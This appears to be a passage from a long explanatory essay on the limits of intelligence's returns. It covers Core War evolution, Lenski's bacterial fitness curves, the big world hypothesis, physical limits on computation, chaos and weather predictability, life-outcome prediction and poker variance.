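In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write and modify warriors, then selected the ones that fought well. They first evolved a specialist against each of 294 warriors written by people. Between them, the specialists beat or tied 96.3% of the 294, but the average specialist beat or tied only 27.9%, because it had adapted to one opponent.

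In the main experiment, each round produced a new warrior that had to fight the champions of all earlier rounds. The researchers ran this from 96 different starting points and compared the champions with a fixed set of 317 human warriors. Champions beat or tied a growing share of this set as the rounds went on, so they were improving overall as well as beating their predecessors. One evolved warrior beat or tied 84.5% of human designs. Old rivals were useful here too, since warriors trained against up to ten previous champions formed 77% fewer rock-paper-scissors cycles than warriors trained against only the latest one.

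The champions' behaviour changed less and less over time. Champions from separate runs also came to behave more alike, though their code stayed just as different. The slowdown comes partly from the method, because the latest champion is one of two opponents in the second round but only one of ten in the tenth. It therefore doesn't prove that new strategies were running out.

With 8,000 cells and battles of 80,000 steps, Core War is a closed world, so it must have an equilibrium that the experiment did not reach. Kumar and colleagues point out that Core War can in principle run any computation and so might support an endless arms race, but that would take unlimited memory.

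### Bacteria that keep improving without new rivals

Improvement can continue for a very long time even when the outside world stays the same. In 1988 Richard Lenski started 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli* in flasks containing a little glucose. Every day, researchers move 1% of each population to fresh liquid, where the bacteria multiply for six or seven generations. Every 500 generations, the researchers freeze a sample, which they can later thaw to let bacteria compete with their ancestors. A population's fitness is its growth rate in such a contest divided by its competitor's.

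Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, describe two curves that Michael Wiser and colleagues had fitted to the first 50,000 generations in 2013. With w as the average fitness relative to the ancestor and t as the number of generations, they are

w = 1 + 0.7007t/(t + 4431)

w = (0.00515t + 1)^0.0950

The upper curve levels off at 1.7007. The lower one is a power law, which keeps rising, but more and more slowly. At 50,000 generations they give 1.64 and 1.70 respectively, so they are hard to tell apart by eye, but the power law fits the data better. Lenski showed in a lecture that a power law fitted to only the first 5,000 generations accurately predicts the next 45,000, while the curve that levels off predicts too little improvement.

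Later data also favour the power law. Lenski's team ran more than 1,100 new contests with samples from nine of the populations. Between generations 40,000 and 60,000, average fitness rose by 5.1%. The power law had predicted 3.9%, and the curve with a ceiling only 1.3%. Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, reanalysed the earlier contests and found the same long-term trend whether they measured fitness per generation or per daily cycle. However, the ranking of the populations differed between the two measures at almost every point.

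The experiment involves some rivalry, because the bacteria change the conditions in the flask for one another. *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous* reports that the advantage of a helpful mutation often depends on how common the mutant is. *Coexisting ecotypes in long-term evolution emerged from interacting trade-offs* describes two strains that have lived side by side in one population for more than 14,000 generations. Lenski and colleagues argue that such interactions should help bacteria against their current neighbours but give no steady advantage over a distant ancestor. If so, most of the measured improvement comes from adapting to the flask.

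That improvement is still specific to competition. *The stagnation paradox* notes that the evolved bacteria produce fewer but larger cells than the ancestor when they grow on their own. One population also evolved the ability to live on citrate, a chemical that had been in the liquid from the beginning, so it gained a new source of food without any change to the flask.

Under this power law, fitness has no upper limit but grows very slowly. For fitness to double, the total number of generations must increase about 1,500-fold. From generation 60,000, the next doubling would take about 89 million more generations, or about 37,000 years at the current pace.

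There may still be a ceiling despite the good fit. National Geographic reports an estimate that another million years of evolution would shorten the time a bacterium takes to divide from 55 minutes to 23, but cautions that physics may set a limit first, for instance on how fast a cell can copy its DNA. Wiser (2015) found the same kind of power law in Avida, which must have a ceiling because its evolving programs run in a computer with finite memory. A curve can therefore follow a power law for a long time even in a closed world. The bacterial data are better evidence that any limit is far away than that none exists.

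### Is the stock of software flaws running out?

In software security, attackers and defenders adapt to each other, and existing software already contains many flaws. Malicious hackers have started to use language models, and Kumar and colleagues describe the arms race between attack and defence as well under way. If AI makes flaws easier to find, people should discover more of them each year, at least for a while.

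Such a rise could mean that attackers and defenders are creating new work for each other, or that better tools are using up an old supply of flaws. It is hard to tell which, because better tools can raise the count for a while without any arms race. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the world's software contains 500,000 undiscovered flaws, programmers add 50,000 a year, and people find and fix a tenth of the stock each year. Discoveries and additions then balance. If AI doubles the share found each year to a fifth, people will at first find 100,000 flaws a year. As the stock shrinks, that rate will fall back towards 50,000 a year, with 250,000 flaws left undiscovered.

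A count that stayed high for years would suggest that new flaws kept appearing. The rivalry might not be the cause, though, because AI also helps people write more software, which brings flaws of its own.

Finding a flaw doesn't remove it, either. Until the software's maintainers write a patch and users install it, each discovery may help an attacker as much as a defender. Kumar and colleagues suggest using systems like theirs to attack software before its release, so that defenders can find flaws first.

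If nobody added to a program and repairs introduced no new flaws, its flaws would eventually run out. Hillis's parasites likewise had no way to defeat a network that could sort every input. Flaws in software as a whole are harder to exhaust because people keep writing more of it and connecting it to more things. Defences do push attackers towards other methods, such as tricking employees, but most new openings probably come from products that people build for reasons unrelated to security. The contest between attackers and defenders may therefore last a very long time, but mainly because people outside it keep building new things to attack.

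## Is the world always bigger than the agent in it?

Neither attackers nor defenders can keep track of all the software in use, let alone the people who use it. Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton argue in *The Big World Hypothesis and its Ramifications for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that agents will stay in this position however much computing power they get. Their hypothesis is that in many decision problems the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its world. Such an agent can't observe everything or store the best action for every situation, so it has to rely on approximations.

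In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, an interview with both men, Sutton says such an agent should keep learning because a rough model of the world is most useful when it fits the part the agent is in now, and the agent keeps moving. Suppose a courier can remember the map of only one of 50 cities and needs a day to learn a new one. If the job moves to a different city every 30 days, a courier who keeps relearning knows the way on 29 days out of 30, while one who sticks to the first map knows it about one day in 50.

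*To Retain or to Adapt?* (2026) describes this as tracking the world instead of memorising it. In its analysis, the trade-off between learning new things and retaining old ones depends mainly on how long each task lasts. If the courier's job moved to a random city every day, relearning would be useless, because each new map would be out of date by the time the courier knew it.

### Why might the world stay bigger?

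One reason the world is bigger than the agent is that it includes the agent. *Embedded World-Models*, an article from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that a complete model of the world would have to contain a complete model of the agent, which would be as big as the agent. An agent with a billion bits of memory would need all of them to record its own current state, leaving none for the rest of the world.

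The world also contains other agents. According to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026), Sutton said in the MIT lecture that other people's minds are too complex to model fully because they are as complex as one's own. More computing power may not help, because other agents get it too. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives Javed and Sutton's example from Go, in which a beginner can be simulated with nearly random moves, but simulating a game against AlphaZero requires a model of its whole strategy. Better sensors also give an agent more to process. A phone camera can now produce more data in a week than was used to train the language model GPT-3.

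The argument from other minds has two weaknesses. The first is that it depends on how computing power is divided, since an agent with 90% of the world's computers would have more than all the others combined. The second is that an agent doesn't always need to predict its rivals. A careful child can hold anyone to a draw at tic-tac-toe without modelling the opponent. A detailed model of a rival is most valuable to an agent that wants to exploit the rival's mistakes or cooperate with it.

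*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts the big world hypothesis with the platonic representation hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. They found that as models of images and text get larger, their representations become more alike, and suggested that the models are converging on a shared statistical picture of reality. If so, a large enough model might simulate the world well. But both hypotheses could be true, because two models can represent the same main features of the world and still leave out most of its detail.

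Javed and Sutton's definition covers "many" problems, as does an earlier summary from Amii (2023), an AI institute in Alberta. That claim is easy to accept. In the interview, Sutton extends it to any agent, which requires an argument that holds for agents of every size.

### What would a big world look like in numbers?

Kumar, Jeon and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, tried to make the hypothesis precise enough to build test worlds from it. Their agent watches a stream of observations and predicts the next one. Its capacity, c, is the amount of information about the past that it can retain. Its error is the average gap between its predictions and those of an agent that remembers everything. They ask for a world in which the best possible error with capacity c is proportional to

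1/cᵏ

for some positive number k. When k is 1, doubling the capacity halves the error. In many standard statistical problems, the error falls exponentially instead, so a moderately large agent has almost nothing left to gain. The table compares invented examples of the two.

| Capacity | Error in a big world, 1/c | Error in a small world, 2^(1−c) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
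| 8 | 0.125 | 0.008 |
| 16 | 0.063 | 0.00003 |

Kumar, Jeon and colleagues call this "no diminishing returns", but that is true only of the proportion of error removed. In the big world, increasing capacity from 1 to 2 lowers the error by 0.5, while increasing it from 8 to 16 lowers the error by only about 0.06. Performance still has a ceiling, an error of zero, though no finite agent reaches it.

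They also require that the best agent of any fixed capacity never stops learning. A large world isn't enough for this; recent experience must also be especially useful. If everything in the past is equally informative about the future, an agent with a full memory gains nothing by replacing old information with new, so it may as well ignore what it sees. This is true of a courier sent to a random city each day, for example.

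Many existing tests make agents keep learning by changing the task from time to time, for example by scrambling the pixels of every image in a new way. Even an agent with perfect memory would have to keep learning in such a test. Kumar, Jeon and colleagues prefer a world whose rules stay the same and which seems to change only because the agent can't remember enough of it. They split the agent's error into a part that comes from forgetting useful information and a part that comes from failing to take it in. Forgetting information that has no bearing on the future adds no error.

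Their demonstration uses Rule 110, a cellular automaton that can carry out any computation if its row of cells is infinitely long. They showed neural networks half of a 32-cell row and had them predict what that half would look like up to 16 steps later. Some networks stopped learning unless the training method kept pulling them back towards their initial settings. For the more distant predictions, doubling a network's size roughly halved its error, which fits the proposed formula over the sizes tested. But a large enough agent could learn this world completely, because a row of 32 cells has only about 4.3 billion possible states. The researchers reset the row every 100 steps to keep it from falling into a loop.

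### An agent made of the same stuff as its world

An imposed limit on an agent's memory seems arbitrary, since someone could always lift it. In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) avoid an arbitrary limit by placing the agent inside the world. One of their examples is John Conway's Game of Life, an endless grid of black and white cells. A cell's next colour depends only on its present colour and those of its eight neighbours, yet a suitable pattern of cells can run any computer program.

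The agent is a program running on a finite patch of such a grid. Some of its cells receive input, some produce output, and the rest serve as memory. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that if the memory's changes over a certain number of steps depend only on its own contents and the input, this arrangement is equivalent to an agent in a partially observable Markov decision process. That is the standard model of an agent that sees only part of its world. Here the world has infinitely many possible states, most of them hidden from the agent.

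The proof mostly translates one description into the other. The memory and its update rule become the agent's way of choosing actions, and the whole grid becomes the state of the world. Because the patch is finite, the agent can't produce some patterns of behaviour. This holds for agents of every size, as Sutton's wider claim requires, but only because Lewandowski and colleagues assume that the grid is endless.

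They then propose a goal for which an agent could always use more capacity. They call it interactivity, and define it with Kolmogorov complexity (shortest program length), K:

interactivity = K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour, given past behaviour)

Behaviour here includes both what the agent observes and what it does. An agent that repeats one action forever scores close to zero because its future is simple, and so does an agent that acts at random, because its past doesn't help predict its future. A high score requires complex behaviour that the past helps predict, much as Hughes and colleagues require both novelty and learnability.

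An agent with capacity C can reach a maximum interactivity between αC and C, up to an additive constant, where α is a fraction below 1. This maximum therefore grows without limit as capacity increases. The upper bound assumes that the agent generates its own behaviour, which is doubtful when observations come from outside. An agent that saw the same long random string twice would have high interactivity without doing anything clever, because the second viewing would be predictable from the first.

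No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so Lewandowski and colleagues use a practical substitute. They make two copies of the agent's predictor, freeze one, and let the other keep learning. The score is the frozen copy's prediction error minus the learning copy's. They prove that an agent pursuing this score does worse if it stops learning, but the scoring rule almost guarantees this. If the agent stops learning, both copies make the same errors and the score is zero. The result doesn't establish whether an agent with an ordinary goal, such as winning at chess, must keep learning.

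In the experiments, the agent saw only its own previous action, a list of 1,000 numbers. Networks that could only scale and add numbers kept their scores up by producing slowly changing waves, and deeper networks scored much higher. Nonlinear networks, which can represent far more complicated functions, soon produced patternless actions and scored badly. Lewandowski and colleagues warn that their training method can be unstable, which may explain part of the difference, and they tested networks of at most four layers. Still, being able to represent more complicated behaviour didn't help a network that couldn't keep learning.

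### When the missing detail doesn't matter

An agent may have nothing to gain from greater intelligence even in a world vastly bigger than itself. For example, a sheet of paper with a tic-tac-toe board on it contains more than 10²³ atoms. No player could model them all, but the best move doesn't depend on any of them.

Atari games are a less extreme case. They show 60 frames a second, and learning programs normally look at only every fifth frame, with almost no loss of performance. Orenstein, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation*, let a program choose how long to repeat each action before looking again, and penalized it for every decision. It made 3.6 decisions a second on average instead of 12, and did better than the standard program in 75% of 46 games. Both programs made the same number of decisions in training, so the one that decided less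 often played for longer. The games in which it reduced computation the most were not reliably the ones in which it improved the most.

An agent can also heat and cool a building without knowing everything about it. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* describes an agent that learned to control three simulated buildings after collecting data for three hours. An "oracle" trained in advance produced only 1.3% and 2.5% lower emissions than the first agent in two of the buildings, but 23% lower in the third, an office. In one building, simple fixed rules matched the oracle's emissions and kept the temperature within limits.

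But *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent that handles many different tasks must have learned an accurate model of its world, so its ability to generalise can't exceed its ability to learn how the world works. A detail that is useless for one task may be essential for another, and it can be hard to tell which details matter. Before the germ theory of disease, most surgeons had no reason to think that invisible life on their hands affected their patients.

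Extra detail may not be worth its cost, even when it always helps. Suppose an agent with c units of capacity loses $1,000,000/c a year to errors, and each unit costs $1 a year. With 1,000 units, errors and capacity each cost it $1,000. Doubling its capacity would save $500 in errors but cost another $1,000. A sensible agent would stop at 1,000 units, where its total cost is lowest, even though more capacity would always reduce its errors.

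The answer changes if the agent's reward depends on the length of task it can finish, as it did for the software engineer who hands over long tasks. If the agent's chance of failing at each step is 1/c, where c is its capacity, doubling its capacity doubles that length. If a task twice as long is worth twice as much, doubling capacity also doubles the reward, whether the agent starts with a thousand units or a million. So we can't work out how much more ability is worth from the size of the world alone.

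### Are there always more problems?

The physicist David Deutsch gives a more optimistic argument for endless gains in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He holds that we will always have problems because our knowledge will always contain errors and gaps, but that we can solve them because the right knowledge would let us achieve anything the laws of physics allow. Solving one problem exposes others. Newton's law of gravity explained the motions of the planets but not how the Sun could pull on them across empty space. Einstein's general relativity explained that, but raised the problem of reconciling gravity with quantum theory.

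Deutsch also argues that people can in principle understand anything that any being can. A person with enough paper can follow any computer program step by step, so the human brain can do any computation that another computer can. If understanding is a kind of computation, a cleverer mind can differ from ours only in speed and memory, and we can increase both with technology. Deutsch compares the belief that some things are beyond human explanation to belief in the supernatural.

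Noam Chomsky and Colin McGinn have argued the opposite. Our minds evolved, so they probably have limits, as other animals' minds do. Chomsky's example is a rat that can learn many mazes but not one whose correct turns follow the prime numbers. Deutsch would reply that rats lack our general ability to create explanations. But even that ability has practical limits. Someone who read a page a minute for 16 hours a day over 60 years would read about 21 million pages. If an explanation needed 100 million pages and couldn't be shortened, no unaided person could follow it. Deutsch's answer is to enhance people's memory and speed, and in that case greater capacity clearly helps.

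The journalist John Horgan argued in *The End of Science* (1996) that the greatest discoveries are largely behind us. Scientists can discover evolution, the structure of DNA or the expansion of the universe only once, just as explorers could map the continents only once. According to Horgan, mostly details and applications remain, along with speculation that nobody can test, such as string theory. In the 1960s, Richard Feynman had made a similar comparison with the discovery of America.

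Some evidence supports Horgan. In 2002 he made a bet with the physicist Michio Kaku, which he later won, that nobody would have received a Nobel Prize for a unified theory of all the forces of nature by 2020. But in 1998 astronomers announced that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, which few had expected. Horgan's claim is hard to test because it is partly a matter of taste whether that counts as a fundamental discovery or as an addition to the big bang theory.

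Even if Horgan is right about the laws of nature, there could still be plenty of problems to solve. A complete theory of physics would still leave us to work out what molecules, brains and economies do under its laws, just as knowing the rules of arithmetic still leaves endless problems. Deutsch seems right that such problems wouldn't run out, but his argument doesn't show that solving later ones would be as valuable as solving earlier ones.

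### How much can fit in a finite region?

Physics may set a limit even if mathematics doesn't. In 1981 Jacob Bekenstein derived an upper limit on the information that a region of space can hold. For a sphere of radius R containing energy E, the limit in bits is

2πRE / (ħc ln 2)

Here ħ is the reduced Planck constant, a very small number from quantum theory, and c is the speed of light. The argument for this limit is that if an object held more information, dropping it into a black hole could reduce total entropy, a measure of disorder, and so break the second law of thermodynamics.

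Energy also limits how fast a system can compute. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin showed that a system with energy E can pass through at most 2E/(πħ) clearly distinct states per second. In 2000 Seth Lloyd applied this limit to a one-kilogram "ultimate laptop". To reach the limit, the laptop would have to turn all its mass into energy, and it would run at over half a billion degrees. In 2002 he did a similar calculation for the universe since the big bang.

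| System | Most information | Most operations |
|---|---|---|
| One kilogram within a radius of 10 cm | 2.6 × 10⁴² bits | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ a second |
| Anything at all within a radius of 10 cm | 1.7 × 10⁶⁸ bits | – |
| The observable universe so far | 10⁹⁰ bits, or 10¹²⁰ including gravity | 10¹²⁰ in total |

A black hole about 11 times as massive as the Earth reaches the limit for anything within a radius of 10 cm. No known technology comes close to these upper limits. A current AI chip does roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so Lloyd's laptop would be more than 10³⁵ times as fast.

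Waiting longer may not remove the limit. If dark energy stays constant, the expansion of the universe will keep speeding up, and distant galaxies will move permanently out of reach. Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman calculated in 2004 that any civilisation could then process only about 10¹²⁰ bits in its entire future. That is about 400 doublings from a single bit, or 600 years at one doubling every 18 months. So if an agent's ability rises by a fixed amount each time its computing power doubles, it can rise at most about 400 times, unless better methods also help.

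Deutsch discusses this possibility and hopes that people might draw energy from dark energy. They could then go on thinking forever, though more and more slowly. Nobody knows what dark energy is, and in 2025 the DESI survey of galaxies found hints that it may be weakening. The finite total for the future is therefore less certain than Bekenstein's limit for a region of a given size and energy.

If these limits hold, then strictly speaking the reachable universe would be a closed world, and an agent in it couldn't keep gaining forever. A finite region left to itself must eventually repeat, and an agent with finite memory can't write down most problems in arithmetic. Lewandowski and colleagues' endless grid wouldn't describe such a universe.

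But the physical limits apply to the agent as well as to its world. Even 10¹²⁰ operations would not be enough for an agent to list Go's roughly 10¹⁷⁰ positions, let alone every possible state of the world around it. "Unlimited" can therefore still mean, in practice, that an agent will run out of matter, energy or time before it runs out of things to learn.

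## How far do chaos and luck limit what intelligence can achieve?

A lack of accurate information about the present may limit an agent long before a lack of matter or energy does. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, point out that a task can leave little room above human ability either because it is so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, like tic-tac-toe, or because it is so hard that even an unlimited intelligence would do it badly. Their post, part of an investigation by the research group AI Impacts, gives as examples of the hard kind chaotic systems, in which tiny errors grow until they ruin any forecast.

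### The predictability horizon

Suppose a forecast starts with a small error δ₀ and becomes useless once the error reaches Δ. In a chaotic system, the error after time t is about δ₀e^(λt), where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, measures how fast errors grow. Setting this equal to Δ and solving for t gives the predictability horizon:

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

If errors double every two days, λ is (ln 2)/2, or about 0.35 per day. A temperature forecast that starts with an error of 0.1°C and becomes useless when the error reaches 3.2°C lasts ten days, because 3.2 is five doublings of 0.1. Halving the initial error adds one more doubling, or two days. Making it a thousand times smaller adds about ten doublings, or 20 days.

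Better measurements always extend the forecast horizon, but each additional 20 days requires another thousandfold improvement. A more intelligent forecaster can design better instruments and models but can't recover digits that nobody measured. Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues note in *Predictability* that the Lyapunov exponent strictly describes how infinitely small errors grow over an infinitely long time. Real errors are larger, and their growth slows as they approach the error of a random guess, so the formula is only a rough guide.

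### Twelve bounces of a pinball

In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) applies this reasoning to a simplified pinball table. Three round discs with a radius R of 2 cm stand in a triangle, at least L = 5 cm apart, and a ball bounces between them without friction. Two balls on parallel paths a small distance d apart hit the curved edge of a disc at slightly different angles. They leave with an angle of at least 2d/R between them, so by the next disc they are at least 2Ld/R apart. Each bounce therefore multiplies the uncertainty in the ball's position by at least 2L/R, which is 5.

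If we know the ball's position to within the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ m, the uncertainty after 12 bounces is 5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ m, or 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disc, so we can't tell whether the ball will hit the next disc. Quantum mechanics rules out much better starting measurements, because measuring the position more precisely makes the velocity less certain. Heninger concludes that no intelligence could predict the ball's path for more than 12 bounces.

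The same calculation shows that extreme precision helps little. Measuring the ball a thousand times less precisely, to a tenth of a micrometre, reduces the number of predictable bounces only from 12 to about eight.

### Lorenz's claim that perfect detail buys only a finite time

In pinball, only physics limits how far we can reduce the initial error. But in 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that fluids in which large and small movements affect each other, such as the atmosphere, can be predicted only for a limited time, however small the initial error. A storm contains clouds, and clouds contain eddies. Errors grow faster in the smaller structures and then spread to the larger ones. Lorenz calculated that forecasters could predict individual clouds about an hour ahead, weather systems a few days ahead and the largest patterns a few weeks ahead.

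Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, explains this with a simple series. A weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes, about 10 km wide in the best global models, and treats the air in each as uniform. Suppose that with perfect observations its forecasts last seven days. Halving the width of the boxes reveals finer detail, but if errors in that detail grow twice as fast, the forecast gains only 3.5 days. The next halving gains 1.75 days, and so on:

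7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days

Three halvings already bring the total to 13.1 days, so infinite computing power after that would add less than one more day.

Near-perfect knowledge of the large weather systems doesn't help for long either. Lorenz (1975), in *Climatic Predictability*, estimated that errors in the smallest movements reach their full size within a fraction of a day. After a day or so, these small-scale errors cause errors in the larger systems of about one degree in temperature and one metre per second in wind speed. The errors in the larger systems then double every three days.

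Nobody has proved that the atmosphere has such a limit. Palmer connects the question to the Navier–Stokes problem, but a theorem about the equations of fluid flow wouldn't by itself tell us how fast errors grow in real weather. *Butterfly effects*, a letter in Physics Today, disputes Lorenz's image of a butterfly in Brazil setting off a tornado in Texas, arguing that friction between air molecules would smother such a small disturbance. Palmer (2024), in a reply with the same title, answers that no rigorous proof or disproof exists. The letter accepts that forecasts have a finite range, so the dispute is mainly about how small a disturbance can matter.

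### Have AI models broken the two-week limit?

Detailed simulations support a limit of roughly two weeks on predicting midlatitude weather. *What is the predictability limit of midlatitude weather?*, a 2019 paper by Fuqing Zhang and colleagues, used global models with grid boxes as small as 3 km wide. It put the current practical limit at about ten days and estimated that cutting the error in the initial conditions to a tenth would extend that limit by up to five days. Kerry Emanuel, a co-author, told Penn State that the limit is around two weeks even in principle.

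Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenged the roughly two-week limit on weather forecasting with GraphCast, a neural network that learned to forecast from decades of past weather. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they repeatedly ran a forecast, compared it with the actual weather, and adjusted the starting conditions to reduce the error. Errors at ten days fell by 86% on average. In a smaller set of forecasts that they tuned over 32 days, useful skill lasted 27.5 days.

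These were not real forecasts, since finding the right starting point requires knowing the later weather. But if errors from small movements always ruined a forecast within two weeks, no starting point should have worked for so long. Vonich and Hakim therefore suggest that the atmosphere's large patterns are predictable for at least 30 days.

Another possibility is that the adjustments partly cancelled GraphCast's own mistakes. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting conditions to a different network, Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. (Pangu-Weather could use only part of the adjusted data, which may explain some of the difference.)

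Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, then kept the original starting conditions and adjusted GraphCast itself to fit each stretch of weather. This improved the forecasts about as much as changing the starting conditions had, so the earlier success doesn't show that the original starting conditions caused the forecast errors. In a further test, they kept a change to the starting conditions only if it improved both networks' forecasts. The gap between the two networks' average improvements shrank from 64% to 10%, which suggests the filter removed many of the changes that helped only GraphCast.

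AI weather models also seem to simulate an atmosphere that is less chaotic than the real one. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, found that tiny errors grow explosively in physics-based models but not in AI models, and *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) reports a similar weakness in four recent models. Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute this to training data that leave out small, fast movements. Pangu-Weather has separate networks for different time steps. Its 24-hour network gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while its 1-hour network does so for only 2.0 days and shows much faster growth of tiny errors.

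The hourly network also takes 24 times as many steps, each of which can add an error, so missing detail may not explain the whole difference. But in a simplified artificial atmosphere, networks given every detail also forecast the large patterns about seven times worse than networks given only those patterns at longer intervals. Learning the average effect of clouds can therefore work better than tracking each one. GraphCast lacks the explosive growth too, so its 30-day fits are weak evidence that the real atmosphere lacks it. The two-week limit still stands for forecasts made in real time.

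Forecasters can predict further ahead if they predict in less detail. Lorenz suggested that slowly changing sea temperatures might show whether a coming season will be warmer than usual, even when nobody can predict the weather on a given day. Dong and Mengaldo (2026), in *S2S-JEPA*, trained a model to predict only the slowly varying parts of the weather. The model was about as good as the leading European physics-based system, and better on several measures five to six weeks ahead. Running an ordinary AI model for longer is less reliable. Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, ran nine models for a simulated year and found that some became unstable, drifted away from realistic conditions or stopped reproducing the seasons.

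### Why are life outcomes so hard to predict?

Heninger and Johnson think that chaos in the brain probably makes some important human behaviour unpredictable too. Nobody has shown this for whole lives, but predictions of how lives turn out have been poor. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) reported the best-known test, the Fragile Families Challenge, in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. Researchers used data on 4,242 American families, with almost 13,000 variables from the child's birth to age nine, to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had faced eviction. Teams trained their models on half the families, and the organisers tested the models on families whose outcomes the teams had not seen.

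The score was

R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions)/(squared error from guessing the average)

A perfect prediction scores 1, and guessing the average for everyone scores 0. The best of 160 teams scored about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.2 means the typical error is about 11% smaller than from guessing the average, because √0.8 is about 0.89. The best entries were slightly better than a simple model with four variables. The teams' predictions were closer to each other than to the truth, so better modelling of the same data would probably not have helped much.

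That doesn't tell us whether the errors came from the data or from the outcomes themselves. In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families and divided the error into two parts. Learning error comes from having too few examples or an unsuitable method, and a large enough dataset could remove it. Irreducible error remains even with unlimited examples, because families with identical records can have different outcomes. For instance, a parent might die after the last survey, or a child might get help from a neighbour whom no survey asked about.

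The challenge probably suffered from both kinds of error. About 2,100 training families is a small sample for 13,000 variables, but the interviews suggested that even a large dataset would leave many outcomes hard to predict. The irreducible error is irreducible only with the recorded variables. An agent that also knew about the neighbour could predict better, but no one making a prediction when the child was nine could have known about an accident that happened later.

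Larger datasets do help predict some outcomes. In *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives*, Savcisens and colleagues (2023) trained a model on detailed Danish health and employment records. It predicted who would die within four years better than earlier methods. But people are often ill before they die, so this result doesn't show that more data would have predicted evictions or school grades.

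### When does luck average out?

Even an agent that knows all the odds can lose. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, nobody who bets before the throw can have more than a 60% chance of winning a single bet. But someone who always bets on heads has about a 98% chance of winning more than half of 101 bets.

In poker, skill can take a very long time to show. Players measure winnings in big blinds, a compulsory bet. Suppose a player wins 0.05 big blinds per hand on average, with a standard deviation (the typical size of the swings) of 10. After n hands, the average total is 0.05n, while the standard deviation of the total is only 10√n. The edge reaches two standard deviations when

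0.05n = 2 × 10√n

which gives √n = 400 and n = 160,000. At 500 hands a week, that takes about six years.

| Hands played | Average winnings | Standard deviation | Chance of being behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 316 | 44% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 1,000 | 31% |
| 40,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 16% |
| 160,000 | 8,000 | 4,000 | 2% |

Luck makes skill harder to detect but doesn't reduce its average value. A player with twice another's edge wins twice as much in the long run and needs only 40,000 hands to show it. A short match between the two would give almost no indication of which is better, so flat results over a few hundred hands are no evidence of a limit to what more skill can gain.

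Repetition helps a player with an edge only if they can keep playing. If the player in the table starts with 1,000 big blinds and can't add more, they have about a 37% chance of eventually going broke despite their edge. With 3,000, the chance is about 5%. Someone who faces a decision only once, such as whether to start a war, may have no later chance to benefit from good judgement.

### Can an agent steer what it can't predict?

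The main reply to arguments from chaos is that an agent can usually intervene in a system instead of only predicting it. In the LessWrong discussion of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, critics accepted the geometry but pointed out that the calculation leaves out the player. A reviewer quotes Gwern's remark that professionals can play for days without losing a ball, until they tire. They catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at a ramp that scores points and sends it back, avoiding the chaotic part of the table. Heninger describes the same strategy, so the two sides mostly disagree about what it implies for intelligence.

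Even among the discs, small corrections could keep the ball on course. Suppose a player can measure its position to within 0.1 mm. Without corrections, the uncertainty grows to 12.5 mm after three bounces and 62.5 mm after four, which is more than the width of a disc. If the player measures the ball again after each bounce and nudges it back exactly as intended, the error never exceeds about 0.5 mm, however long the game lasts.

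Chaos can even reduce the energy needed to steer a system, because the system amplifies corrections as well as errors. In the 1980s NASA used very little fuel to redirect an old spacecraft, ISEE-3, to a comet. The combined gravity of the Earth, Moon and Sun turned small changes of speed into large changes of course.

The controller doesn't have to be clever, either. One critic gives the example of experimental fusion reactors, where fast but fairly simple control systems hold a chaotic plasma in place. The critic argues that speed, good predictions and powerful interventions can substitute for one another. That weakens the case that chaos prevents control, but it also means a cleverer controller may do little better than a fast, simple one.

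An agent can also hedge, or choose a plan that needs no forecast. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* says people should ask an AI for plans that don't rely on predicting unpredictable things. Suppose a farmer must plant months before anyone can know whether the year will be wet or dry, and each is equally likely. The profits below are invented.

| Farmer's choice | Wet year | Dry year | Average |
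|---|---|---|---|
| Thirsty crop | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Hardy crop | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| The better crop each year, with a perfect forecast | 100 | 60 | 80 |
| Thirsty crop, spending 10 on irrigation in dry years | 100 | 90 | 95 |

A farmer who has no rain forecast can hedge by planting a hardy crop, which recovers part of what the forecast would have been worth. Irrigation is better than a perfect forecast, because the farmer can wait to see whether rain comes and water the crop if it doesn't.

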